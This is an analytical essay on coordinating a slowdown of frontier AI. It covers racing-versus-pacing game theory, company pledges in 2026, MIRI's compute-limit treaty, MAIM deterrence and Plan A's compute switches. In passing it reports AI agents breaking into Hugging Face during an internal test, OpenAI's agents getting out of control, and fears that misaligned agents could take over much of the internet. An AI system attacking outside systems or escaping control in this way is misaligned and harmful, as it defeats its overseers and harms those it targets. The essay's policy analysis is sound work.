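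Each firm sees at once if the other speeds up and can respond immediately, so neither can race alone for long. Speeding up only turns joint pacing into joint racing, which is why this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Pacing therefore becomes an equilibrium at the same hazard, (1 − g)(α − β), at which it becomes better for both firms than joint racing.

Racing stops being an equilibrium only at a higher hazard, (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 in the example. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead, is exactly at the safety level, and expects its rival to race whatever happens. If it slows to the speed of safety for a while, it avoids the hazard λ but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. Its rival advances just as fast either way, so β makes no difference. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

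These are the ranges of effective hazard for three speeds of safety, with the same α and β:

| Speed of safety | Only racing | Racing and pacing both possible | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.2 | below 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.24 | above 0.24 |
| g = 0.5 | below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.15 | above 0.15 |
| g = 0.8 | below 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.06 | above 0.06 |

With g = 0.5, a hazard of 0.12 and a discount rate of 0.25, pacing is worth about 6.7 years of current profit and racing about 5.9. Both firms know this, but each will still race if it expects the other to, so they are in the trust dilemma that states may also face. If the hazard were above 0.15, even a firm that expected its rival to race would have a reason to slow down when it was ahead.

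So A. Nobody's stronger claim doesn't hold for these firms, which compete and care only about profit but can still hold back. But at a low hazard of 0.05, both firms in the model race knowing the danger, even though that hazard adds up to a 39% chance of disaster over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted everyone else's losses.

Surprisingly, fiercer competition can let firms slow down together at a lower hazard. If β rises from 0.1 to 0.28, each firm's progress harms its rival almost as much as it helps the firm itself, so both gain very little by advancing together. The hazard at which pacing becomes possible falls from 0.10 to 0.01, although racing remains an equilibrium up to 0.15. Firms that mostly take customers from each other therefore have little to lose by slowing down together, but whether they do depends almost entirely on whether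 each trusts the other to slow down too.

Faster safety progress also favors pacing, because firms that keep to the speed of safety then give up less growth. Research that raises g has this effect, but research that only makes it less deadly to run ahead of safety lowers λ and may move the firms back into the range where they race. A similar concern about making a race somewhat less dangerous arose in the models of states.

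The firms' starting point also matters. Suppose they are already above the safety level, with the same hazard of 0.12. If they pause, they give up growth and stay in danger until safety catches up. With the numbers above, two evenly matched firms would wait about seven months at most. If they expected safety to take longer, they would race, even under the pacing strategy. If MIRI is right that alignment could take generations, profit-driven companies would never pause long enough.

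The model has only two firms, which agree about the risk and can see where the safety level is. Real companies can't see it and have to act on their estimates of the hazard, so two firms that believed it was 0.05 would race even if it was really 0.20. Companies could therefore choose ruin without knowing it. There are also more than two companies at the frontier, and one with a low estimate of the danger could keep racing and expose all the others to it.

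### Why it matters what rivals can see

Pacing works in this model because no firm can get far ahead in secret. In practice, companies' internal systems are more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between a firm developing a capability and deploying it. Its rival can observe the capability only once it is deployed, so a firm that races in secret builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. When the hazard is in the middle range, this makes pacing possible only if the lag is short enough. When the hazard is lower, pacing fails whatever the lag, and when it is higher, pacing is possible whatever the lag.

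In the example with a hazard of 0.12, cheating becomes worthwhile when the lag exceeds about 3.2 years. With a hazard of 0.105, the limit is only about eight months. Labs don't usually hide a model for years, but if profits, risk and discounting all ran ten times as fast, the 3.2-year limit would shrink to less than four months. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release for about that long, from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

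Holding back a dangerous AI system may be prudent, but it also makes a company's progress harder for rivals to judge. An embedded evaluator, an outside inspector who works inside the company, could help by reporting progress before release. This version of the model probably understates the danger of secrecy because it assumes that hidden systems pose no risk until the company deploys them, even though the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test.

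Armstrong and colleagues find that a leader takes fewer precautions when it can see a close rival, which seems to conflict with the case for openness. But even in their model, when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking, it can be safer for each team to know everyone's capability than to know only its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that public information is less risky than private information. Although rivals cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close together, they compete less when they learn that they are far apart.

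The disagreement comes partly from what the competitors can do with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once, so they can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how much risk to run. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can respond if one breaks the truce, so knowledge deters cheating. Openness should therefore help companies that are trying to slow down together more than companies that are racing. An evaluator who confirms that a rival has slowed down is more useful than a leaked test score showing that the rival is two weeks behind.

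### What companies gave up in 2026

A company that intends to race can still sign a letter calling for restraint. Its statements are weak evidence of its intentions unless it gives something up to make them or arranges to lose something if it goes back on them.

In February, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In June it said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This resembles the pacing strategy, but it didn't require Anthropic to act until the others joined in. The blogger at Tech Trenches called it a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse.

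*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American law also discourages a joint pause. Courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them, and a court might treat an agreed pause the same way. In an older case, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition between engineers was bad for public safety. A company that pauses on its own faces little legal risk, because it has agreed to nothing. But the commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a joint pause work would also be evidence of an agreement. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't need an agreement, since each responds to what the other does. They do need to see each other's progress, which real companies could hardly arrange without talking.

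In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down. The letter showed that many employees were worried, but it didn't commit their employers to anything. By August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the race seemed to be under a caution flag, though nobody had formally agreed to slow down.

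In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, because current models, unlike those of 2023, were worth studying. His plan called for embedded evaluators at every frontier company, then common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

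Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Altman acknowledged that monitoring and similar precautions had "significant costs" but said pacing would be worth them, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

A company that gives outsiders the access of an employee loses some secrecy and may have to face embarrassing findings, but it still decides much about the audit. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said such audits would be "company-controlled" until the companies settled and published the details. Anthropic's heavy redactions in METR's assessment support her point.

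In the White House accord of 29 September, the leading AI companies agreed with President Trump to police themselves through internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce the agreement in court. It might still help if it created habits that later became rules. But because it carries no penalties, one company's signature gives its rivals very little reason to slow down.

OpenAI paused part of its training in August and again in September, and it put off going public while it worked on safety. It made these sacrifices because its own agents had gotten out of control, and a company has good reason to stop and repair a system that has just attacked someone. The pauses are evidence that companies will slow down when they see a danger in their own products, but they are weaker evidence of what companies will do when the danger is still a forecast.

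### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company slowing down before an accident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it.

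Anthropic gave up other things too. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable, though safety research was exempt.

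It is hard to judge how much all this slowed Anthropic. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the delay. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check when training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But in its October prospectus, Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of more than a month. As Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. The delay was partly meant to stop thieves from copying the model, which protects the company's business as well as the public.

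Rivals didn't visibly follow. OpenAI released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and not a strong source, counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. But the companies may have trained those models well before releasing them, and under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind should race until it catches up. If Anthropic was ahead, its rivals' behavior in the autumn was therefore consistent with both strategies. Whether they slow down once they catch up will show which one they are following.

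So far, investors haven't obviously punished Anthropic for its caution. They bought $81 billion of its shares on 19 November, in the largest public offering on record, even though the prospectus listed the delay among the risks. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. Customers may be less patient. In September, the promises of Anthropic and OpenAI unsettled some start-ups that depend on the two companies, as Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*.

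Competition for staff can reward caution. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates cite safety because they think it will get them hired. He also points out that Anthropic competes on safety by racing toward superintelligence, which encourages others to race. That seems right, because companies can push one another to improve safeguards while all developing AI too fast for those safeguards to be adequate.

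### Turning promises into rules

By the end of November, several of the companies were asking for limits that would bind them all. Amodei wanted Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. He also wanted independent audits and for the government to be able to block training or releases. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before each further step. They warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was too far beyond human understanding, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

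OpenAI also published the perplexity of its models, a measure of how well they predict text, and suggested that companies use it to track their pace. A shared measure would help reveal hidden progress, as long as companies reported their scores honestly and before release.

Companies in the middle range of the model would have good reason to ask for such rules. They would prefer to slow down together but fear that a rival would race, and a law could remove that fear. It would also remove the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its competitors.

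David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, sees a less noble motive. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups can't. In September, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, also objected to a few powerful companies in one country setting the rules behind an antitrust waiver. These objections apply more strongly to audits and paperwork required of everyone than to a compulsory wait between frontier models, which would mainly slow the companies asking for it. A company can also want protection from competitors and sincerely fear disaster, so a selfish motive wouldn't show that the rule was bad.

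None of these rules was in force at the start of December. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California had proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors, and that Congress had a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would cover catastrophic risks from AI that improves itself. Ya Libnan notes that there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Meanwhile, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies' most powerful internal models were too dangerous to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones, which puts pressure on the companies from inside. Less cautious people would not necessarily replace employees who refused to continue, and a company that lost many of its best researchers at once might struggle to replace them.

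Rules that bound every American company would still leave companies elsewhere free to race. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. By Amodei's own estimate, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Lifland is right about how long it would take, American companies can't gain enough time by slowing down only among themselves.

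## How states could hold each other back

Even if the United States and China agreed to slow down, neither would take the other's word that it was complying. Some proposals rely on a treaty with inspections, others on threats, and the most detailed plan of 2026 uses both.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sort the possible responses to advanced AI into four scenarios. Under Off Switch and Halt, states build the laws, inspections and chip controls they would need to stop dangerous AI development on demand, and at some point they use them. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development everywhere else. Light-Touch means that private companies carry on with little interference, much as they do now. Under Threat of Sabotage, states keep one another's progress slow by threatening to interfere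 with it. Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, rate the risks like this:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

("Bad lock-in" means getting permanently stuck with something harmful, such as a worldwide dictatorship.)

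They consider only the halt acceptable. It guards well against loss of control because nobody builds a superintelligence until researchers have good reason to think they can control it, which might take decades. A national project would have to keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid a war, get past any technical limits, align its systems, turn its lead into dominance, and avoid a power grab at home. If each of these were 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance of managing all seven would be under half. They think Light-Touch is unlikely to last, since governments will step in once AI matters militarily. While it lasts, developers will probably release very capable models that anyone can download, including people who want biological weapons.

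These ratings are judgments, and the column on loss of control reflects MIRI's pessimism about alignment. Someone who shares Karnofsky's outlook might give the national project a middling rating there. But neither the risk of war nor the case for building an off switch depends on how hard alignment is. People who doubt the danger can still support an off switch, because building one doesn't commit anyone to using it.

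### A treaty to halt AI development

MIRI has also drafted the treaty it wants, with commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would join first. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

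The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could admit more members later. It would decide by consensus, so either country could block any loosening of the limits. A technical body would run the inspections and could change the limits for up to 30 days in an emergency. Other states would have a strong incentive to join, because only members could own large numbers of AI chips or the machines that make them. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

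The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses, and bans new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and give inspectors access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector must then each approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. People can keep using existing models but can't train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The technical body can exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

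These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times what the draft would allow. MIRI would rather limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, and setting the limit too high could be fatal. A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons for much the same reason.

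### Finding the chips

Governments can enforce limits on training because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips. Under the draft, anyone with a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work.

An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training, so a cluster of n H100s needs about F / (n × 10¹⁵) seconds to complete a run of F FLOP. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the two thresholds, and when MIRI expects the authorities to have registered each cluster.

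| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

Except for the very largest clusters, which are hard to hide, the authorities would register each kind at about the time it could finish a banned run. (The treaty text gives states only 120 days to round up every cluster, which looks optimistic beside MIRI's own schedule.)

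An H100 chip uses about as much power as an average American home. A data center with 100,000 of them needs as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. But a hundred H100s use only as much as a hundred homes, so investigators would need sales records, informants and searches to find small clusters. New chips are easier to track because very few factories can make them. Inside a declared data center, inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work. They could also connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, chips connected this way could run a finished model but not train a large one.

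A government could still try to hide a project. MIRI thinks smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. With 100,000 of them in one place, someone could finish a banned run in under three hours and do about 3,000 times that much training in a year. MIRI points out that the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not what share, so inspectors could find nearly all of a country's chips and still miss enough for a serious project.

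Such a project would also need a building, a power supply, technicians and researchers, and anyone involved might reveal it. The draft offers them asylum, and those who feared superintelligence would have a reason to take it. I think this makes a large secret project very risky for whoever orders it, but it doesn't rule one out. Whether a smaller one could succeed depends on how much computing power a superintelligence needs, which nobody knows.

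### Restricting research

Counting chips isn't enough if researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The ban on training starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and permission becomes necessary at 10²², a hundredfold gap. At that rate, progress would close the gap in

log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

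After that, anyone could train a model as capable as the ones the treaty was meant to prevent, without asking permission. Sixteen chips would need only a week for training that had once taken them two years. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave nearly two years' worth of improvement at once.

The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. The ban also covers better AI chips and methods for training a model across many scattered sites. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modeling would continue. If these restrictions cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a hypothetical factor of 1.2, closing the hundredfold gap would take about 25 years.

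To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work on banned topics, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, which is few enough to track. But MIRI admits that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI, which would be much harder to detect.

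AI systems that do research pose another problem. When MIRI wrote the draft, it judged that running existing models wouldn't speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. That is less true now that automated researchers can invent and test training methods for days at a time. Inspectors would need to know what existing models were working on, as well as whether anyone was training new ones, and MIRI warned that the first would be much harder to verify.

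The ban on research is also critics' best reason to fear tyranny. It would cover teaching and publishing as well as experiments, and MIRI suggests that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A government could use such powers against people it disliked. MIRI replies that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because an aligned superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivaled power. It also notes that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research. Narrow powers and international oversight, it argues, would reduce abuse.

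That is a fair comparison if one expects superintelligence soon, and a weak one otherwise. Barnett and Scher themselves rate a halt's risk of bad lock-in as medium. A long halt also needs either tight limits on the research of several thousand specialists or, later, intrusive monitoring of nearly everybody. If algorithms keep improving, home computers will eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and a government determined to maintain the halt would have to monitor those too. MIRI doubts that this is possible and thinks it would be wrong.

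### What would happen to violators

A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days and ask for a surprise inspection. If the Council approves, inspectors must have access within 24 hours. The Council can then order closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions.

If these measures fail, or there is no time for them, the draft allows "Protective Actions": hacking a project's computers, seizing its chips or bombing its data center. A member may use them if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the state it acts against has signed. The member must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not take territory. The other members promise not to retaliate. A state can leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it must give up its large chip clusters,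 and it can still be a target afterward.

These rules would work better against small countries than against the United States and China, the two that matter most. The Council needs consensus to order an inspection or declare a violation, and these two countries are its only initial members, so each could block action against itself. Refusing an inspection would look very suspicious, and the draft lets each country run its own intelligence effort. But if either became convinced that the other was cheating, its last resort would be to attack a nuclear power alone and hope that its target kept the promise not to retaliate. The treaty would make such an attack less likely by giving both sides better information and other things to try first, but it would still ultimately depend on deterrence, as MIRI acknowledges.

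### Deterrence without a treaty

If a treaty would ultimately depend on threats anyway, perhaps states could rely on threats alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes such an arrangement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, states that understand what advanced AI could do would sabotage any rival project that threatened to dominate them. Knowing this, no state would make an all-out bid for superintelligence. Barnett and Scher note that their Threat of Sabotage scenario resembles MAIM. The strategy Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive in AI and chips.

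An advantage of MAIM over a treaty is that it needs very little cooperation, since each state only has to look after its own security. But Barnett and Scher think it is stable only if states can monitor and disrupt one another's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let foreign governments spy on the project and sabotage it. Today's huge data centers are easy to see and hard to defend, but both could change if frontier AI came to need far fewer chips.

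The threat also works only if both sides know what would trigger an attack. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability p that a rival's project will lead to its defeat or to a loss of control. Let D be the harm if that happens and K the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. If sabotage would reliably stop the project, attacking is worthwhile when

p > K/D.

If sabotaging a project would harm a state a fifth as much as the disaster it fears, the state attacks once it puts the risk, p, above 20%. The country running the project might believe that its rival puts the risk at 10%, and carry on, when the rival actually puts it at 30%. This can end in an attack even if neither side is reckless. It is just as dangerous for both governments to think the risk is 10% when it is really 30%, because the rival then sees too little danger to attack and the project goes ahead.

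A limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP avoids part of this problem, because two governments that disagree completely about the risk can still agree on whether someone has passed the limit. But the limit is itself a guess about where the danger starts. States that relied on MAIM could adopt such a number informally, which would take them much of the way to a treaty. Barnett and Scher hope for something like this and ask what might turn a standoff into an agreement with verification.

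### AI 2040: Plan A

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo's team released a proposal on 9 July 2026 that combines an agreement with built-in threats. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when companies would otherwise have built it. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes the US government behaves wisely, while every other government does what it realistically would, including trying to thwart the United States when that benefits them.

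Under the deal, both countries first declare what chips they have, and the world temporarily stops training new models, as hardlyworking1 explains in *Executive summary*. Inspectors from each side then follow every new chip from the factory and track down the old ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Nearly all chips move to licensed data centers that the other country can audit, using monitoring equipment that might take one or two years to develop.

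There is no world regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) note in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. In one scenario, AI companies resume training under a shared ceiling on capability, which two governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the companies stop when their AIs reach the level of the most brilliant humans, and they use those AIs to work on alignment before going further.

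MIRI's treaty has no end date, whereas Plan A is designed to finish within a decade or two. Alexander doubts that an agreement could last much longer. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down over the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The schedule also matters for secret projects. Plan A assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5% of its chips and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. It calculates that such a project would take over a decade to give China a decisive advantage, and by then the official projects should be well ahead.

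The answer to improving algorithms is similar. Alexander accepts that no deal of this kind can work once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university department's computers. He thinks modest measures could slow algorithmic progress, but that stopping it completely might take authoritarian methods or a general economic slowdown. Plan A is therefore meant to reach safety before the algorithms get that good. If alignment turned out to need 50 years, the plan would be in trouble, while MIRI's treaty could in principle continue.

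Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that tracking chips is much more ordinary than the "Orwellian dystopia" critics have called it. His argument is stronger than theirs on chips, since hardly anyone owns enough of them to notice the tracking. Later parts of the plan are more intrusive. To stop people from misusing what the AIs invent, states would confine AI-driven industry to special zones and monitor those heavily.

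### Making the computers hostage

Plan A deals with cheating by the United States and China through Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, on China's border, and its chips would keep working only while China sent them encrypted "continue" messages. China would likewise build its data centers in Canada. If either country broke the deal, the other could shut down or destroy its computers without attacking its territory. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM. MIRI mentions both measures as possible additions to its treaty but leaves them out to keep threats to a minimum.

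In the formula above, Plan A makes K much smaller. A threat to switch off some computers is more believable than a threat to bomb a nuclear power, so it should deter cheating better. For the same reason, a nervous government would need less evidence before it carried out the threat. The other side could respond by switching off its rival's computers, which makes acting rashly riskier. But by the 2030s both economies would depend on those machines, and a leader might be tempted to use the switch in a quarrel over something else, such as Taiwan.

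The switches are also meant to guard against a sudden jump in AI capability if the deal collapsed. While the deal lasted, both countries would build up enormous computing power without using it to make AI as capable as it could be. After a collapse, companies could use all of it at once, and AI might improve far faster than if nobody had ever slowed down. Forethought argues that this danger matters little to someone who already thinks the default course is 99% likely to end in extinction, but a great deal to someone who puts the risk at 10%, partly because a shortage of chips might otherwise have kept progress gradual.

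Some invented numbers show how much depends on the switches. Suppose the deal has a 30% chance of collapsing, the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it holds, and all that unused computing power raises the risk to 60% if it collapses. The total risk is

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 21.5%.

The deal is worth making if the default risk is 50%, but not if it is 10%. Suppose destroying the extra computers returns the world to the default risk if the deal collapses. The total risk then falls to 18.5% when the default is 50% and to 6.5% when it is 10%, so the deal is worth making in both cases.

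All of this depends on the switches working and on both sides using them. MIRI doubts that the security of current chips would stop a determined government, so engineers would need to develop better security first. Hidden chips are also more dangerous after the deal collapses. They might be 1.5% of a country's stock while the deal lasts, but they could be most of the chips left in the world if both sides destroyed everything they had declared.

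### Why either country would stay in the deal

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half a deal, because it explains how each government could watch the other and destroy its computers but not how the two would make decisions together. They would have to decide when to raise the ceiling, by how much, and whether an ambiguous experiment counted as a violation. MIRI's draft offers a rigid answer, which is that the existing limits stay in force if the two countries can't agree. That is safe as long as both prefer the halt to no treaty, but a country that wanted higher limits might eventually withdraw.

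Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show that a state has broken a rule, but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule when its leaders, technology or relative power change. He also disputes supporters' description of the arrangement as "trustless", because each side would have to trust the original declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and believe that the other wasn't using inspections to spy.

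Both points seem right, but the first applies to every treaty, and some treaties have lasted for decades. If the two states are in a trust dilemma, inspections can keep them in the deal by easing each one's fear that the other is cheating. But inspections can't keep a government in the deal if it expects to win a race safely. China is behind, so Alexander expects it to welcome an enforced tie. The United States would be giving up a lead, and Plan A avoids this problem by assuming that the American government is wise from the start.

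One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would connect AI with China at all. He thought a frightened American government would rather take over the AI companies, which would be easier to explain to voters and wouldn't need anyone else's consent. That would be closer to Barnett and Scher's national project than to Plan A.

### What the two governments have agreed

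The existing arrangements are far more modest. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The Chinese government calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides also reached an unwritten understanding in Shenzhen that humans should keep control of military decisions, similar to a 2024 agreement about nuclear weapons. None of these arrangements limits what companies may train, and both governments have rejected a slowdown. The day after the announcement, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

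*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a hypothetical path from the present to the full treaty. In the first stage, the two countries' leaders make a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, and start tracking chips. In the second, officials set up secure communication lines, exchange confidential lists of data centers every year, and warn each other before major training runs. Limits on training come only in the third stage, along with tests of the equipment for verifying them. So far the two countries have talks, a channel for incidents and a promise about weapons, which belong near the start of this path. The channel can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't give either side anything to inspect.

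Their refusal to slow down doesn't show that a treaty is out of reach. MIRI wrote its draft knowing that the political will was missing, and Alexander says that Plan A is meant to be ready when a crisis makes governments look for a plan. But a treaty gets harder to enforce the longer governments wait. Each year there are more chips in more places, governments have had more time to build secret data centers, and developers can do more with the same hardware. If algorithms have kept improving threefold a year since August 2025, a training run at MIRI's limit would now produce a model about as capable as one that needed four times the computing power then.

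Several of the early steps don't require either country to slow down. Governments could record where their AI chips are and pay for research into tamper-proof monitoring. They could also avoid building hidden data centers, since these would make any later declaration harder to believe. Barnett and Scher would count all of this as work on the off switch. A government that still planned to race could do most of it without falling behind.

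## What a halt would buy and how it could end

If governments halted the development of more capable AI and the halt held, the result would only be a delay unless people used the time to make further development safe or kept the halt in place forever. There are four main proposals for how the halt could end. People could solve alignment by themselves, solve it with the help of AI held at a fixed level of capability, make human beings more intelligent first, or never build superintelligence.

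These endings need very different amounts of time, and the longer a halt has to last, the more likely it is to collapse before it reaches its ending. The table uses invented yearly rates to show how likely a halt is to last if its chance of collapse stays the same every year.

| Chance of collapse each year | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 40 years | Lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
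| 3% | 74% | 30% | 5% |

If a halt collapsed, that wouldn't amount to defeat, because people would keep whatever they had learned during it. But they would be racing to build advanced AI again, perhaps with better chips than before.

### Alignment research by people alone

MIRI thinks alignment research might take generations. Under its draft treaty, researchers could study existing models but not build more capable ones. They would have to find a method that works on a superintelligence without testing it on anything close to one, and other people would have to recognize that the method was right. The effort could fail if nobody finds a method, if people accept a persuasive wrong one, or if the halt collapses first.

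Opponents of a pause argued in 2023 that the extra time would be nearly worthless. Engineers learn by building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, they said. A pause would have left researchers testing their ideas on models no stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4, which these critics thought was already well aligned. They also pointed to the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study and worked on theory and toy experiments. MIRI itself later admitted that its efforts had failed. In the critics' view, the most useful advance since then had been to train models on people's ratings of their answers, which made the models more helpful as well as better behaved. If alignment and capability research are that hard to separate, a halt to capability research might stop progress on alignment too.

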